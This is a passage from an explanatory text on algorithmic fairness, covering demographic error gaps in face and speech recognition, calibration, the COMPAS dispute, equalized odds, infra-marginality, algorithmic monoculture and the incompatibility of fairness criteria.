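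However, a small difference in error rates can have a large effect when a system searches for a face in a gallery (a database of stored photographs). Many systems compare the face with every entry, so each entry is another chance of a false match. In an example from NIST, a gallery holds 20,000 women and 80,000 men. The false match rate per comparison is 1 in 100,000 between women and 1 in 10 million between men, and the system never confuses a woman with a man. If the police search for 1,000 women and 1,000 men who are not in the gallery, they should expect about 200 false alarms for the women and 8 for the men, even though the rates per comparison differ by only about a thousandth of a percentage point. The industry association's point holds for unlocking a phone but not for searching a large database.

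### Gender Shades and the follow-up audit

Buolamwini and Gebru's *Gender Shades* (2018) made unequal performance a public issue. They tested commercial software from Microsoft, IBM and the Chinese company Face++ that labeled a face as male or female. Existing test sets consisted mostly of lighter-skinned people, so they built their own from photographs of 1,270 members of parliament in Rwanda, Senegal, South Africa, Iceland, Finland and Sweden. They classified each person's skin as darker or lighter using a scale that dermatologists use.

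*Actionable Auditing* (2019), a follow-up by Raji and Buolamwini, tested the three companies' updated software on the same photographs and added two companies the first study had not named. The table gives error rates, with the follow-up's figures after the arrows.

| Company | Darker women | Darker men | Lighter women | Lighter men |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 20.8% → 1.5% | 6.0% → 0.3% | 1.7% → 0.3% | 0.0% → 0.0% |
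| Face++ | 34.5% → 4.1% | 0.7% → 1.3% | 6.0% → 1.0% | 0.8% → 0.5% |
| IBM | 34.7% → 17.0% | 12.0% → 0.6% | 7.1% → 2.4% | 0.3% → 0.3% |
| Amazon (follow-up only) | 31.4% | 1.3% | 7.1% | 0.0% |
| Kairos (follow-up only) | 22.5% | 1.3% | 6.4% | 0.0% |

The gaps in the first study are far too large to be chance. The test set included 271 darker-skinned women, and IBM's original error rate of 34.7% for this group has a 95% confidence interval of about 29% to 40%. Overall accuracy hid the problem, because Microsoft's system was wrong about only 6% of all the faces.

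Raji and Buolamwini argue that publicly naming companies pushed them to improve. The two companies that were not in the first study had high error rates, which fits that explanation, but nobody had measured their earlier software for comparison. The three named companies also knew what the test set looked like by the time they were retested, so some of their improvement may not carry over to other photographs.

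*Gender Shades* tested how well systems guess someone's gender from a photograph, which is a different task from matching two photographs. People often cite it as evidence about police face recognition anyway. NIST lists confusing face analysis with face recognition among the faults of press coverage.

### NIST's tests of face recognition

Face recognition algorithms can match faces less accurately for some groups than for others. For its *Face Recognition Vendor Test* (2019), NIST tested 189 algorithms on 18.27 million photographs of 8.49 million people, all from US government databases. It found that false positive rates often varied between groups by a factor of 10 to more than 100, and false negative rates often by a factor of less than 3. Some algorithms had much smaller gaps, and the most equitable ones were also among the most accurate.

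NIST's explanatory slides of December 2025 show that gaps in error rates between groups can still be very large. One algorithm, with its threshold set for about 3 false matches in 100,000 comparisons, wrongly matched about 1 in 16,000 pairs of Polish men aged 20 to 35 and about 1 in 72 pairs of Nigerian women over 65, a rate roughly 220 times as high.

In a separate test of database searches, NIST highlights an algorithm whose false positive rate was about 200 times as high for East Asian women as for East European women. Part of this gap arose because the database held 3.4 times as many East Asian women, which created more chances of a wrong match. Dividing by 3.4 still leaves a rate per comparison roughly 60 times as high. With another algorithm NIST highlights from the same test, the rate was never more than three times that of East European women. Claims that face recognition is biased,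 or is no longer biased, should therefore name the algorithm.

The latest results have not changed this. Singal (2026) writes in *NIST 1:1 results show facial verification accuracy race is tightening* that the leading algorithms are converging on the established benchmarks and that competition is moving to demographic performance and difficult photographs. In *NIST FRTE 1:1 update shows shifting leaders, persistent demographic disparities*, Singal (2026) reports that the September update brought new leaders but that disparities between groups persisted.

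Such gaps can persist through years of rapid progress. The Federation of American Scientists notes that error rates have roughly halved every two years in some evaluations. If every group's error rate halves, the difference between groups also halves, but the ratio stays the same. A critic who compares ratios can therefore be right that the software is as unequal as before, even when a vendor truthfully reports great improvement for Black women.

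The performance gaps between groups can shrink. Biometric Update's *NIST biometric age estimation update show demographic, accuracy gains* (2026) reports that both average errors and demographic disparities were falling among the newest programs that estimate a person's age from a photograph.

### Speech recognition

The standard metric for speech recognition is the word error rate, which is the number of words a system gets wrong, leaves out or adds, divided by the number of words the speaker said. In *Racial disparities in automated speech recognition*, Koenecke and colleagues (2020) tested systems from Amazon, Apple, Google, IBM and Microsoft on interviews with 73 Black and 42 white Americans. The average word error rate was 35% for the Black speakers and 19% for the white speakers. The gap remained when speakers from both groups said identical phrases, so it was due at least partly to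 pronunciation and not just to grammar or vocabulary.

An average word error rate can miss the errors that matter most. In *Careless Whisper* (2024), Koenecke and other colleagues found that about 1% of transcripts from OpenAI's Whisper contained phrases or whole sentences that nobody had said. This happened more often to people with aphasia, a language disorder, apparently because they paused for longer. A few invented sentences barely change the word error rate, but even one in a medical record could do real harm.

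### Scores that mean the same for everyone

So far, performance has meant how often a system is right about the members of a group. Equal performance can also mean that people who act on the system's output can interpret it the same way for every group. A doctor who sees a risk score of 80%, for example, wants it to mean the same thing for every patient. The makers of COMPAS defended their tool on similar grounds.

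Pfohl, Harris and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding challenges to the interpretation of disaggregated evaluations of algorithmic fairness*, distinguish sufficiency from a stricter kind of calibration. A system can satisfy sufficiency even if the predicted outcome occurs for only 60% of the people it scores at 80%, as long as that rate is the same in every group. Perfect calibration requires the rate to be 80%.

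Even a perfectly calibrated system can have very different positive predictive values for different groups. In an invented example, a hospital's AI flags patients whose risk of developing an infection is above 50%. Each risk score is the patient's true probability of infection, given what the hospital has recorded.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Scores | Half the patients 10%, half 90% | Half the patients 40%, half 60% |
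| Base rate | 50% | 50% |
| Positive predictive value | 90% | 60% |
| Accuracy | 90% | 60% |
| False positive rate | 10% | 40% |

The scores are perfectly calibrated for both groups, yet a flag is much less reliable for group B. Doctors can tell this from the scores, but not if they see only the flags. For this reason alone, the hospital would do better to display the scores.

Calibration also has a serious weakness as a test of quality. If the AI gave every patient in group B a score of 50%, it would remain perfectly calibrated, but its scores would not help the doctor identify who was likely to fall ill. Pfohl and colleagues likewise warn that badly fitting models with severe fairness problems can satisfy sufficiency.

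### Why gaps arise

When a system works less well for one group, the usual explanation is a shortage of training data from that group. The Federation of American Scientists names unbalanced data as one cause of bias in face recognition, and Li and colleagues suggest it as a cause of uneven performance generally.

NIST's *FRTE Demographics* gives different causes for the two kinds of error. False negatives depend heavily on the quality of the photograph. Poor lighting can underexpose dark skin or overexpose fair skin, and a camera at the wrong height will photograph very tall or short people at an angle. False positives occur even with excellent photographs, and can arise when the developer trained the algorithm on too few people from a group. A border agency with too many false negatives might therefore start by improving its cameras, but this would do little to reduce false positives.

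Some inputs are harder even with good equipment. In *Gendered Differences in Face Recognition Accuracy Explained by Hairstyles, Makeup, and Facial Morphology* (2021), Albiero and colleagues investigated why face recognition is less accurate for women. Women's hair tends to cover more of the face. When the researchers compared photographs with equal amounts of visible face, women's higher false non-match rate largely went away. Their false match rate remained higher, because pictures of two different women were on average more alike than pictures of two different men.

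Errors in the ground truth can hide a gap in accuracy between groups, as with the benefits tool, or create one. Suppose a diagnostic system is right about 95% of patients in both groups, but the recorded diagnoses are wrong for 2% of group A and 12% of group B. If the system's mistakes are unrelated to those in the records, it will appear 93% accurate for group A and 84% for group B. Collecting more records of the same quality would not remove this apparent gap.

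### Experiments with balanced training data

Scarce data is only part of the explanation for gaps between groups, so balancing the training data doesn't always close them. *Gender imbalance in medical imaging datasets produces biased classifiers for computer-aided diagnosis* (Larrazabal et al., 2020) reports a well-known experiment in which balancing mostly worked. The researchers trained systems to recognize diseases in chest X-rays and varied the proportions of women and men in the data. Systems did worse on whichever sex was scarce or absent in their training data. Those trained on an even mix did about as well on each sex as systems trained only on that sex.

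Weng and colleagues (2023) found in *Are Sex-based Physiological Differences the Cause of Gender Bias for Chest X-ray Diagnosis?* that imbalance was not the only cause of the performance gaps between women and men, and that relative performance for the two groups differed strongly between two public datasets. They suspected that breast tissue might obscure the lungs in women's X-rays, but cropping the breasts out of the images did not remove the gaps.

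In face recognition, balancing the training data across groups has often failed to make accuracy equal. In *How Does Gender Balance In Training Data Affect Face Recognition Accuracy?*, Albiero, Zhang and Bowyer (2020) trained 42 models on data with seven ratios of men to women. Equal numbers of men and women did not produce equal accuracy, and the gap was smallest when the training data contained more men. In *Rethinking Common Assumptions to Mitigate Racial Bias in Face Recognition Datasets*, Gwilliam and colleagues (2021) found that training only on African faces led to less racial bias than training on a balanced set.

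In NIST's 2019 study, algorithms developed in Asia did not show the large gap in one-to-one false positives between Asian and white faces that other algorithms did. NIST commented that more diverse training data may produce more equitable outcomes (infoDOCKET, *New NIST Study Evaluates Effects of Race, Age, Sex on Face Recognition*, 2019). But the study compared finished products, and developers in Asia may differ from others in more than their data.

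These results are compatible if the members of some groups are harder to tell apart or to photograph well. Balancing the data then removes only the part of the gap caused by a shortage of data, and those groups may need more than an equal share. Balancing is also difficult in practice. One common academic dataset has ten million images of about 100,000 people, and commercial developers generally don't disclose the details of their datasets.

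### Levelling down

A developer can also equalize performance by making a system worse for the people it serves best. Mittelstadt, Wachter and Russell (2023) call this levelling down in *The Unfairness of Fair Machine Learning*, and argue that many standard fairness methods do it because they are designed to shrink the gap between groups by any means. If a screening tool detects 90% of cancers in one group and 80% in another, its developer could equalize the rates by discarding some correct alarms in the first group. Some patients in that group would die without any benefit to the other group.

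The danger appeared in an experiment by Albiero, Zhang and Bowyer, where the training data that minimized the gap between women and men did not give the highest accuracy for either group.

Advocates can reply that nobody who complains about errors on darker-skinned women is asking for more errors on lighter-skinned men. The companies in *Gender Shades* didn't respond by adding errors for lighter-skinned men either. Results for every group improved or stayed about the same, except that Face++ made about two more errors on darker-skinned men. This is a good defence of the advocates but not of the metric, because a regulator who measures only the gap between groups would still reward a developer for closing it by making the system worse for the better-served group.

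Mittelstadt, Wachter and Russell recommend minimum standards of performance that a system must meet for every group. Pfohl and colleagues describe a related approach, in which developers try to maximize performance for the group the system serves worst. Neither approach gives anyone a reason to make a system worse, but both allow some inequality to remain. Allowing it seems clearly right in medical diagnosis, because a correct diagnosis for one patient takes nothing from another. It is less clear when people compete for the same thing. If a hiring tool recognizes talent better in one group than in another, improving it further for the first group may reduce the second group's chances of getting a job.

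### Gaps in well-built models

Pfohl and colleagues raise the more fundamental objection that even the best possible model will usually perform unequally. They mean a model that gives each person the true probability of the outcome given the available information. The hospital's AI in the example above does this, and it was 90% accurate for group A and 60% for group B. More data of the same kind would not improve it, because the true risks of group B's patients cluster around the middle of the scale. Social conditions that affect health can produce such differences between populations, and a large, representative dataset will reflect them.

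They propose checking how much of a gap such differences explain. The evaluators choose a control variable, reweight the whole population so that it matches group *a* on that variable, and compute

*Tₐ* = (performance for group *a*) − (performance for the reweighted population)

If *Tₐ* is about zero, the variable accounts for the group's results. Suppose a face recognition system is 95% accurate on well-lit photographs and 75% accurate on dim ones, whoever is in them. If 80% of group A's photographs and 40% of group B's are well lit, the system's accuracy is 91% for A and 83% for B. Reweighting everyone's photographs so that only 40% are well lit gives an overall accuracy of 83%, the same as group B's, so *Tₐ* for group B is zero and lighting explains the group's lower accuracy.

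Which variable to control for depends on how the groups differ. If they have different inputs but the same relationship between inputs and outcomes, controlling for the inputs is enough. If they differ only in their base rates, controlling for the outcome works, provided the model doesn't use group membership. Controlling for the risk score tests sufficiency.

Pfohl and colleagues tried the method on US census data, with one model that predicted whether a person earned more than $50,000 and another that predicted whether they had public health insurance. Differences in the inputs explained much of the gap in performance between racial and ethnic groups for the income model, but generally not for the insurance model. Telling the insurance model a person's race or ethnicity improved its predictions for nearly all the groups, so a rule against using race would have made the model work less well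 for most of the people it is meant to protect.

Explaining a gap doesn't necessarily make it acceptable, though. The face recognition system still fails group B more often, and its owner could buy better lights. The hospital's AI is the best possible only for the information the hospital collects, and another blood test might separate group B's patients as clearly as group A's. A gap can show that someone chose inputs that suit one group better than another, even though, as Pfohl and colleagues point out, it doesn't prove the model is badly built.

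The method can also lead people to excuse a poor model. Pfohl and colleagues acknowledge that controlling for the inputs can't always distinguish a gap caused by real differences from one caused by too little data on a group. They also assume that the data represent the population and that the recorded outcomes are unbiased, so the method does not solve the selective labels problem. A hospital that tests mainly the patients who seem most ill has that problem, as does a benefits office that checks only flagged applications.

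## When are a system's mistakes fairly distributed?

In 2016 the news organization ProPublica published an article about COMPAS, software that estimates how likely a criminal defendant is to reoffend. Its reporters compared a defendant COMPAS had rated high risk, who faced no new charges, with one it had rated low risk, who later broke into a warehouse, stole thousands of dollars' worth of electronics and got an eight-year prison term.

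Overrating a defendant's risk may keep a harmless person in jail before trial, while underrating it may expose somebody else to a crime. Accuracy counts each as one mistake, so equal accuracy doesn't show that a system's errors are well distributed. In ProPublica's data, COMPAS had similar accuracy for Black defendants (64%) and white defendants (67%). Yet 60% of its mistakes about Black defendants overrated their risk, while 57% of its mistakes about white defendants underrated it.

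### Four measures of error

People on the receiving end of a system's mistakes have different questions about them, and each question needs its own denominator.

| Measure | Mistakes counted | Divided by | Question | Who might ask it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| False positive rate | Wrongly flagged people | Everyone for whom the prediction is untrue | "If I'm not going to reoffend, how likely am I to get flagged anyway?" | A defendant who means to stay out of trouble |
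| False negative rate | Missed people | Everyone for whom the prediction is true | "If I have the disease, how likely is the system to miss it?" | A patient |
| False positive share | Wrongly flagged people | The whole group | "How many of us does the system wrongly accuse?" | A neighborhood organizer |
| False discovery rate | Wrongly flagged people | Everyone flagged | "I've been flagged. How likely is that to be a mistake?" | A benefit claimant under investigation, or the claimant's lawyer |

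The false positive rate best matches the complaint of innocent people, but nobody can tell exactly who belongs in its denominator when the flags are assigned. Even a defendant with good intentions can't be sure of staying out of trouble for two years. The denominator of the false discovery rate is everyone who was flagged, which is known at the time, so this rate is more useful to a person deciding whether to contest a flag.

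Amsterdam chose the false positive share for its welfare fraud tool. This measures the burden on a group as a whole, but it can make a terrible system look good. If 90% of a group's applications contained errors and a tool flagged every application, the false positive share would be only 10%, but the false positive rate would be 100%, because the tool would flag every error-free application.

The false negative rate is hard to interpret because the person the system misses is not always the one harmed. A patient whose cancer goes undetected bears the harm, but a defendant whose risk of reoffending COMPAS underestimates probably benefits. Any harm then falls on a future victim, who may belong to another group.

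### The dispute over COMPAS

ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* describes the data and method. Most people booked into jail in Broward County, Florida, answered a questionnaire, which COMPAS used to calculate risk scores from 1 to 10. The county used the scores mainly to decide whom to release before trial. The reporters used a public records request to obtain the scores of all 18,610 people assessed in 2013 and 2014, and kept the 11,757 assessed before trial. They matched these to court records by name and date of birth, then checked who was arrested again within two years, leaving out traffic tickets and some minor violations.

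COMPAS labels scores of 1 to 4 low, 5 to 7 medium and 8 to 10 high. ProPublica counted medium and high scores as "higher risk". It had two full years of data on 7,214 people, of whom 6,150 were Black or white. The percentages below come from its published counts.

| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Number of people | 3,696 | 2,454 |
| Base rate (new arrest within two years) | 51.4% | 39.4% |
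| Selection rate (labeled higher risk) | 58.8% | 34.8% |
| False positive rate | 44.9% | 23.5% |
| False negative rate | 28.0% | 47.7% |
| False positive share | 21.8% | 14.2% |
| False discovery rate | 37.0% | 40.9% |
| Accuracy | 63.8% | 67.0% |

ProPublica focused on the false positive and false negative rates. Among defendants who did not reoffend, Black people were nearly twice as likely as white people to be labeled higher risk. Among those who did reoffend, white people were much more likely to be labeled low risk. ProPublica concluded that COMPAS was biased against Black defendants.

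Northpointe, the company that developed COMPAS, answered with a 37-page critique. *Response to ProPublica*, on the website of equivant, which now sells the software, "unequivocally rejects" the conclusion of racial bias. Northpointe argued that its scores predicted reoffending equally well for both races. Among defendants labeled higher-risk, 63% of Black defendants and 59% of white defendants were arrested again, so a judge could rely on the label about equally for either race. COMPAS also ranked people by risk about equally well within each race.

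ProPublica's complaint was about well-distributed error, and Northpointe's defense was about equal performance. They did not disagree about the main figures. ProPublica had itself published the positive predictive values of 63% and 59%, although it described them as how often the algorithm "correctly predicted recidivism", which sounds like accuracy. Because the base rates differed (51% and 39%), no imperfect tool could have equalized both the predictive values and the error rates.

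ProPublica's *technical response to northpointe* answered the charge that grouping medium with high scores had inflated the false positive rates. Counting only high scores lowered the rates to 16% for Black defendants and 5% for white defendants, but it widened the relative gap between the two groups, which settled the point in ProPublica's favor.

It was on weaker ground with likelihood ratios. A likelihood ratio is the share of reoffenders who get the higher-risk label divided by the share of non-reoffenders who get it, and it was 1.61 for Black defendants and 2.23 for white defendants. ProPublica inferred that a white defendant with a higher score was more likely to reoffend than a Black defendant with one. That doesn't follow, because the ratio only says how much the label should change one's estimate. Multiplying each group's initial odds of reoffending by its ratio gives

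- Black defendants: 1.06 × 1.61 ≈ 1.70, or a 63% chance
- White defendants: 0.65 × 2.23 ≈ 1.45, or a 59% chance

The label was stronger evidence about white defendants, but their base rate was lower, so those who received it were still slightly less likely to reoffend.

ProPublica also fitted a statistical model that controlled for age, sex, criminal history and later reoffending. In that model, Black defendants were still 45% more likely than white defendants to get a higher score. This makes it harder to attribute the whole gap to reoffending rates, but it doesn't show that COMPAS used race, since other answers on the questionnaire may correlate with race.

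All of these figures use a new arrest as the ground truth for reoffending, so they carry over any discrimination in policing. Barenstein (2019), in *ProPublica’s COMPAS Data Revisited*, found an important mistake in the datasets that ProPublica built to study reoffending within two years. A dataset with too many or too few reoffenders gives the wrong base rates and predictive values. It may still give roughly the right false positive and false negative rates, because the false positive rate is calculated only among non-reoffenders and the false negative rate only among reoffenders.

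The argument about race drew attention away from a clearer failure to meet Northpointe's own standard. Among people rated high risk, ProPublica estimated that 47.5% of women and 61.2% of men reoffended within two years. A high score therefore overstated women's risk relative to men's. Northpointe sold a version designed for women, but Broward County did not use it.

COMPAS scores the risk of violent crime separately. Among defendants it labeled higher-risk for violence, 79% of Black defendants and 83% of white defendants had no new arrest for a violent offense in the following two years. These false discovery rates are fairly equal, so comparing the groups would not reveal a problem. But a defendant of either race could reasonably object to a judge who treated the label as a prediction of violence.

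### Equalized odds and equal opportunity

If unequal error rates are the problem, a developer can try to equalize them. Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016), in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*, gave the standard definitions and a method. Their main example is lending, where *Y* = 1 means that a person would repay a loan and *Ŷ* = 1 means that the lender approves it. With *A* for the person's group, equalized odds requires

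P(*Ŷ* = 1 | *A* = 0, *Y* = *y*) = P(*Ŷ* = 1 | *A* = 1, *Y* = *y*), for both *y* = 0 and *y* = 1

The lender must approve the same share of repayers in each group, and the same share of defaulters. Equal opportunity is a weaker condition that applies only to people who would repay (*y* = 1). They must have the same chance of a loan whatever their group, but the lender may approve different shares of defaulters in each group.

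In lending, equal opportunity means equal false negative rates across groups, because the mistake that hurts people who would repay is refusing them a loan. For a tool like COMPAS, where "positive" means dangerous, the same idea requires equal false positive rates.

A lender can usually achieve equal opportunity by setting a separate threshold for each group. Suppose a credit score predicts repayment better for group A than for group B. The lender sets a threshold for group A at which it approves 80% of repayers and 20% of defaulters, and one for group B at which it approves 80% of repayers and 40% of defaulters. This satisfies equal opportunity but not equalized odds.

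To satisfy both conditions, the lender could approve more of group A's defaulters, but it needs a lottery because no single threshold approves 80% of the group's repayers and 40% of its defaulters. The lender sets a stricter threshold for group A, at which it approves 70% of repayers and 10% of defaulters, and then approves a random third of the applicants below it. The lottery adds a third of the remaining 30% of repayers and a third of the remaining 90% of defaulters, bringing the totals to 80% and 40%. More generally, the lender approves everyone above an upper threshold, rejects everyone below a lower one, and uses a lottery for applicants in between.

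This is levelling down, since the lottery makes the lender's decisions about group A worse without benefiting group B. Hardt and colleagues accept that equalized odds limits accuracy for everyone to what is achievable for the group that is hardest to predict.

They tested the method on 301,536 credit scores from 2003 for Asian, Black, Hispanic and white Americans. Anyone who fell at least 90 days behind on a debt in the next 18 to 24 months counted as a defaulter. Their imaginary lender made money on applicants with at least an 82% chance of not defaulting, equivalent to a credit score of 620, a common cut-off.

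| Lending rule | What is equal across races | Profit, as a share of the maximum |
|---|---|---|
| Most profitable threshold for each race | The chance of repayment at the threshold | 100% |
| Race-blind | The threshold score | 99.3% |
| Equal opportunity | The share of repayers who qualify | 92.8% |
| Equalized odds | The shares of repayers and of defaulters who qualify | 80.2% |
| Demographic parity | The share of all people who qualify | 69.8% |

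Among people who would have repaid, Black people were much less likely to qualify under the race-blind rule than white or Asian people. Demographic parity reversed this disadvantage, while equal opportunity removed it at less than a quarter of the cost. The exact costs mean little for real banks, because the researchers counted a default on any account, which is far more common than a default on a particular new loan.

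Hardt and colleagues also argue that their conditions give companies a reason to improve. A lender with poor information about a small group can often ignore the problem, even though it turns away reliable borrowers in that group. If the lender must approve the same share of reliable borrowers in every group, it has to make more bad loans to the group it understands poorly. The lender then loses money because of its own uncertainty, and it can reduce those losses by collecting better data.

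Hardt and colleagues acknowledge that error rates alone cannot show whether a score is unfair. They imagine two lending scores. One relies partly on race, or on a stand-in for it such as the languages a person speaks at home. The other relies only on income, which directly affects whether people repay and happens to differ by race. Many people would call the first racial profiling and the second ordinary lending. But Hardt and colleagues constructed the cases so that scores, groups and outcomes have exactly the same statistical relationship in both. No test that uses only those three things can tell the cases apart, so they recommend treating unequal error rates as a reason to investigate and not as proof of unfairness.

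### Infra-marginality

Corbett-Davies and Goel argue in *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness* (2018) that unequal error rates are a poor guide to unfairness. They think a decision-maker should estimate each person's risk as accurately as possible and apply one threshold to everyone. Comparing people at the margin, just above and just below the threshold, then shows whether every group faces the same standard. Error rates also depend on people far from the margin, a problem economists call infra-marginality.

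In a hypothetical example, a court knows each defendant's true risk of reoffending, which is either 10% or 60%, and detains everyone whose risk is 60%.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Defendants at 60% risk, all detained | 500 | 200 |
| Defendants at 10% risk, all released | 500 | 800 |
| Detained, but would not have reoffended | 200 | 80 |
| False positive rate | 200 / 650 = 31% | 80 / 800 = 10% |
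| False negative rate | 50 / 350 = 14% | 80 / 200 = 40% |
| False discovery rate | 200 / 500 = 40% | 80 / 200 = 40% |

The court treats any two people with the same risk identically, yet group A's false positive rate is three times group B's, and group B's false negative rate is nearly three times group A's. ProPublica found the same pattern in Broward County. The pattern alone therefore can't show that COMPAS held Black defendants to a harsher standard.

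Corbett-Davies and Goel worked out what equalizing false positive rates would require in the Broward data, where 21% of Black defendants and 12% of white defendants were later arrested for a violent offense. They supposed that a judge should detain anyone with at least a 25% risk of violence. Equalizing the rates would require a threshold of about 31% for Black defendants and 17% for white defendants. (The 2018 text reverses these two figures, but that would widen the gap in false positive rates and contradict the statement that white defendants would face too strict a threshold.) A judge would then detain a white defendant with a 20% risk and release a Black defendant with a 30% risk. Since most violent crime is between people who know each other, Corbett-Davies and Goel expect Black communities to suffer most from the releases.

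A developer could also equalize the rates by making the scores worse. Corbett-Davies and Goel measured the scores' quality by the AUC, the probability that a random reoffender scores higher than a random non-reoffender. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5. The AUC was 0.76 for Black defendants and 0.75 for white defendants, so the higher false positive rate for Black defendants did not come from poorer information about them. This counts against the hope that requiring equal error rates would prompt developers to collect better data where it is lacking. Corbett-Davies and Goel then made the scores of Black defendants less informative by replacing high and low scores with averages. The false positive rates became equal once the AUC for Black defendants had fallen to 0.57, barely better than guessing.

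Even a change in policing can alter the false positive rate. Suppose the police in Broward County had arrested another 1,000 Black people for minor drug offenses, and all of them had received low scores and not reoffended. The rate for Black defendants would have fallen from 45% to 29%, although COMPAS would have wrongly labeled the same number of people high risk.

These arguments show that a gap in error rates is not proof of a double standard. But a critic may be objecting to the burden itself. The invented court jails 200 harmless people from group A and 80 from an equally large group B, and its consistency doesn't help them. Besides changing its thresholds, the court could collect better information, like the hospital with its infection scores, or do something less drastic than jailing people.

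The single threshold is also only as fair as the risk estimates. Corbett-Davies and Goel acknowledge that arrest records can overstate the risk of Black defendants, though they consider arrests for violence less vulnerable to this problem. They also describe how a bank could discriminate with perfectly calibrated scores. If it scored applicants only by neighborhood and ignored their incomes, it could refuse creditworthy people in poor areas while applying the same threshold to everyone. Anyone who defends unequal error rates by citing a common threshold should therefore show that the score uses the relevant information and predicts the intended outcome.

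### When many systems fail the same person

All four measures describe one system at a time, but most job seekers apply to more than one employer. If employers use similar software, they may all reject the same applicants. *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (Kleinberg and Raghavan, 2021) defines algorithmic monoculture as many decision-makers relying on the same algorithm. *Algorithmic Pluralism* (2023) reports that over 60% of Fortune 100 companies used the same résumé-screening service. It also describes Creel and Hellman's argument that shutting the same people out at this scale is unfair to them even if overall accuracy is high.

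Suppose three employers each wrongly reject 10% of the same 1,000 qualified applicants. If their mistakes are unrelated, about 271 applicants are wrongly rejected at least once, but only about one is rejected by all three. If the employers share an algorithm that makes the same mistakes for each of them, all three reject the same 100 applicants, and the other 900 are never wrongly rejected. Either way, the employers make 300 mistakes in total and each has a false negative rate of 10%, so auditing them separately would not reveal the difference.

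Bommasani, Creel and colleagues (2022), in *Picking on the Same Person*, call this concentration outcome homogenization and measure it as

*H* = (share of people whom every system fails) / (product of the systems' failure rates)

The denominator is the share that would fail everywhere if the failures were unrelated. In the example, *H* is 1 with unrelated failures and 0.10 / 0.001 = 100 with a shared algorithm.

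To test whether shared components raise *H*, researchers trained sets of models on the same records or on different records from the same source. The data included German credit contracts and US census responses. Models that shared training data generally failed the same people more often than models that didn't, even though the error rates were almost the same. Sharing a foundation model, a large general-purpose model that developers adapt to particular tasks, had mixed effects. In a test on photographs of celebrities, models trained from scratch failed on the same people more often than models built on a shared foundation model.

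The effect was consistently stronger for individuals than for racial groups. In the census data, *H* stayed close to 1 for racial groups but was higher for individuals, so an audit that compared only racial groups would have missed most of the effect.

Using different companies' language models does not guarantee independent mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) examined the answers of 71 models on one public leaderboard of multiple-choice questions and 349 on another. When two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on the first leaderboard and 42% on the second, compared with 33% and 13% by chance. Models from the same company or with the same underlying design agreed more often. So did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies, which suggests that the problem may get worse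 as models improve.

Kim and colleagues then simulated hiring with real résumés and 20 models. Each firm interviewed the quarter of applicants that its model ranked highest for the same job description. If 20 firms ranked applicants at random, only about 0.3% of applicants should get no interview. When each firm used a randomly chosen language model, about 20% got none. If all the firms used the same model, the figure would be 75%, since every firm would interview the same quarter. Some of the 20% may have been poorly suited to the job, so that figure does not measure error alone.

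Hedden and Raghavan (2026), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, doubt that monoculture, where many firms use the same algorithm, excludes more people from work. If 100 people compete for 90 jobs, ten will go without however the firms choose. An applicant whom the first firm ranks second may well be the next firm's first choice, even if both use the same algorithm. Using many algorithms doesn't protect everyone, because an applicant could come second on every list and still get no job.

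A second simulation by Kim and colleagues supports part of this reply. It had 60 applicants and 30 firms with one vacancy each. The applicants who found jobs got them at firms they liked better when all the firms used one model. A shared model also reduced the advantage of people with time to apply widely. Sending 30 applications rather than one roughly doubled an applicant's chance of a job under a shared model, but multiplied it by about seven when firms ranked applicants at random.

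The reply works for jobs because their number is roughly fixed. It is much weaker for fraud checks or medical diagnosis, where a mistake about one person doesn't create a vacancy for another. A patient who asks for a second opinion gains little if both doctors rely on the same model. A claimant whom three agencies wrongly investigate at once may be unable to pay the rent, even if each agency's false positive rate is low and equal across groups.

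## Can one system satisfy all three conceptions?

If two groups have different base rates, no system can give them equal selection rates, equal predictive values and equal error rates at once. These are the usual statistical forms of representation, equal performance and well-distributed error, respectively. This result leaves more room for improvement than people often assume.

Both proofs use the true positive rate (TPR), which is how often the system flags people who actually have the outcome it is meant to predict. It equals one minus the false negative rate.

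### Equal selection rates and equal error rates

Everyone a system flags is either a true positive or a false positive. If *p* is a group's base rate, true positives make up *p* × TPR of the group and false positives make up (1 − *p*) × FPR, where FPR is the false positive rate. Therefore

selection rate = *p* × TPR + (1 − *p*) × FPR

In the invented benefits case, this gives 0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 50% for group A and 0.2 × 0.5 + 0.8 × 0.125 = 20% for group B.

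Now suppose the tool satisfies equalized odds, so that TPR and FPR are the same for both groups. Subtracting one group's selection rate from the other's leaves

difference in selection rates = (*p*_A − *p*_B) × (TPR − FPR)

The difference is zero only if the base rates are equal or TPR equals FPR. If TPR equals FPR, the tool flags applications with and without errors at the same rate, which is no better than choosing applications at random.

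Bargh, Choenni and ter Braak (2026), in *Unravelling the (In)compatibility of Statistical-Parity and Equalized-Odds*, prove the same result and illustrate it with a bank that shortlists mortgage applicants. A third of the 6,000 experienced workers who apply would repay on time, but only a tenth of the 2,000 young workers would. If the bank shortlists 70% of repayers and 30% of non-repayers in each group, the error rates match, but it shortlists 43% of the experienced workers and 34% of the young ones. It could instead shortlist 30% of each group, including 70% of each group's repayers, but it would then shortlist 10% of the experienced non-repayers and 26% of the young ones. All the rates match if the bank shortlists 30% of repayers and 30% of non-repayers in each group. Bargh and colleagues say this can be seen as fair by all three criteria, but the shortlist is no better than a random one.

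Better prediction does not remove this conflict. A perfect predictor has a TPR of 1 and an FPR of 0, so its selection rates differ by as much as the base rates. *Fairness in Machine Learning* (Procaccia and de Raaij, 2026) gives an example in which two of the four people in one group are qualified, and two of the three in the other. A classifier that is right about everyone selects half of the first group and two thirds of the second, so it fails demographic parity.

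Even with a perfect predictor, the benefits office makes 300 mistakes if it must flag 350 applications from each group. The total is the same for any equal number of flags from 200 to 500, but the number determines which group bears the mistakes. With 200 flags per group, all 300 are missed errors in group A, and with 500 they are all needless checks in group B.

### Equal predictive values and equal error rates

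The other conflict involves the positive predictive value (PPV). Rearranging PPV = TP / (TP + FP) gives

FP = TP × (1 − PPV) / PPV

In a group of *N* people, TP is *p* × TPR × *N*, and (1 − *p*) × *N* people have no error. Dividing FP by the number of people with no error gives the identity that Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, used to explain the COMPAS dispute:

FPR = *p* / (1 − *p*) × (1 − PPV) / PPV × TPR

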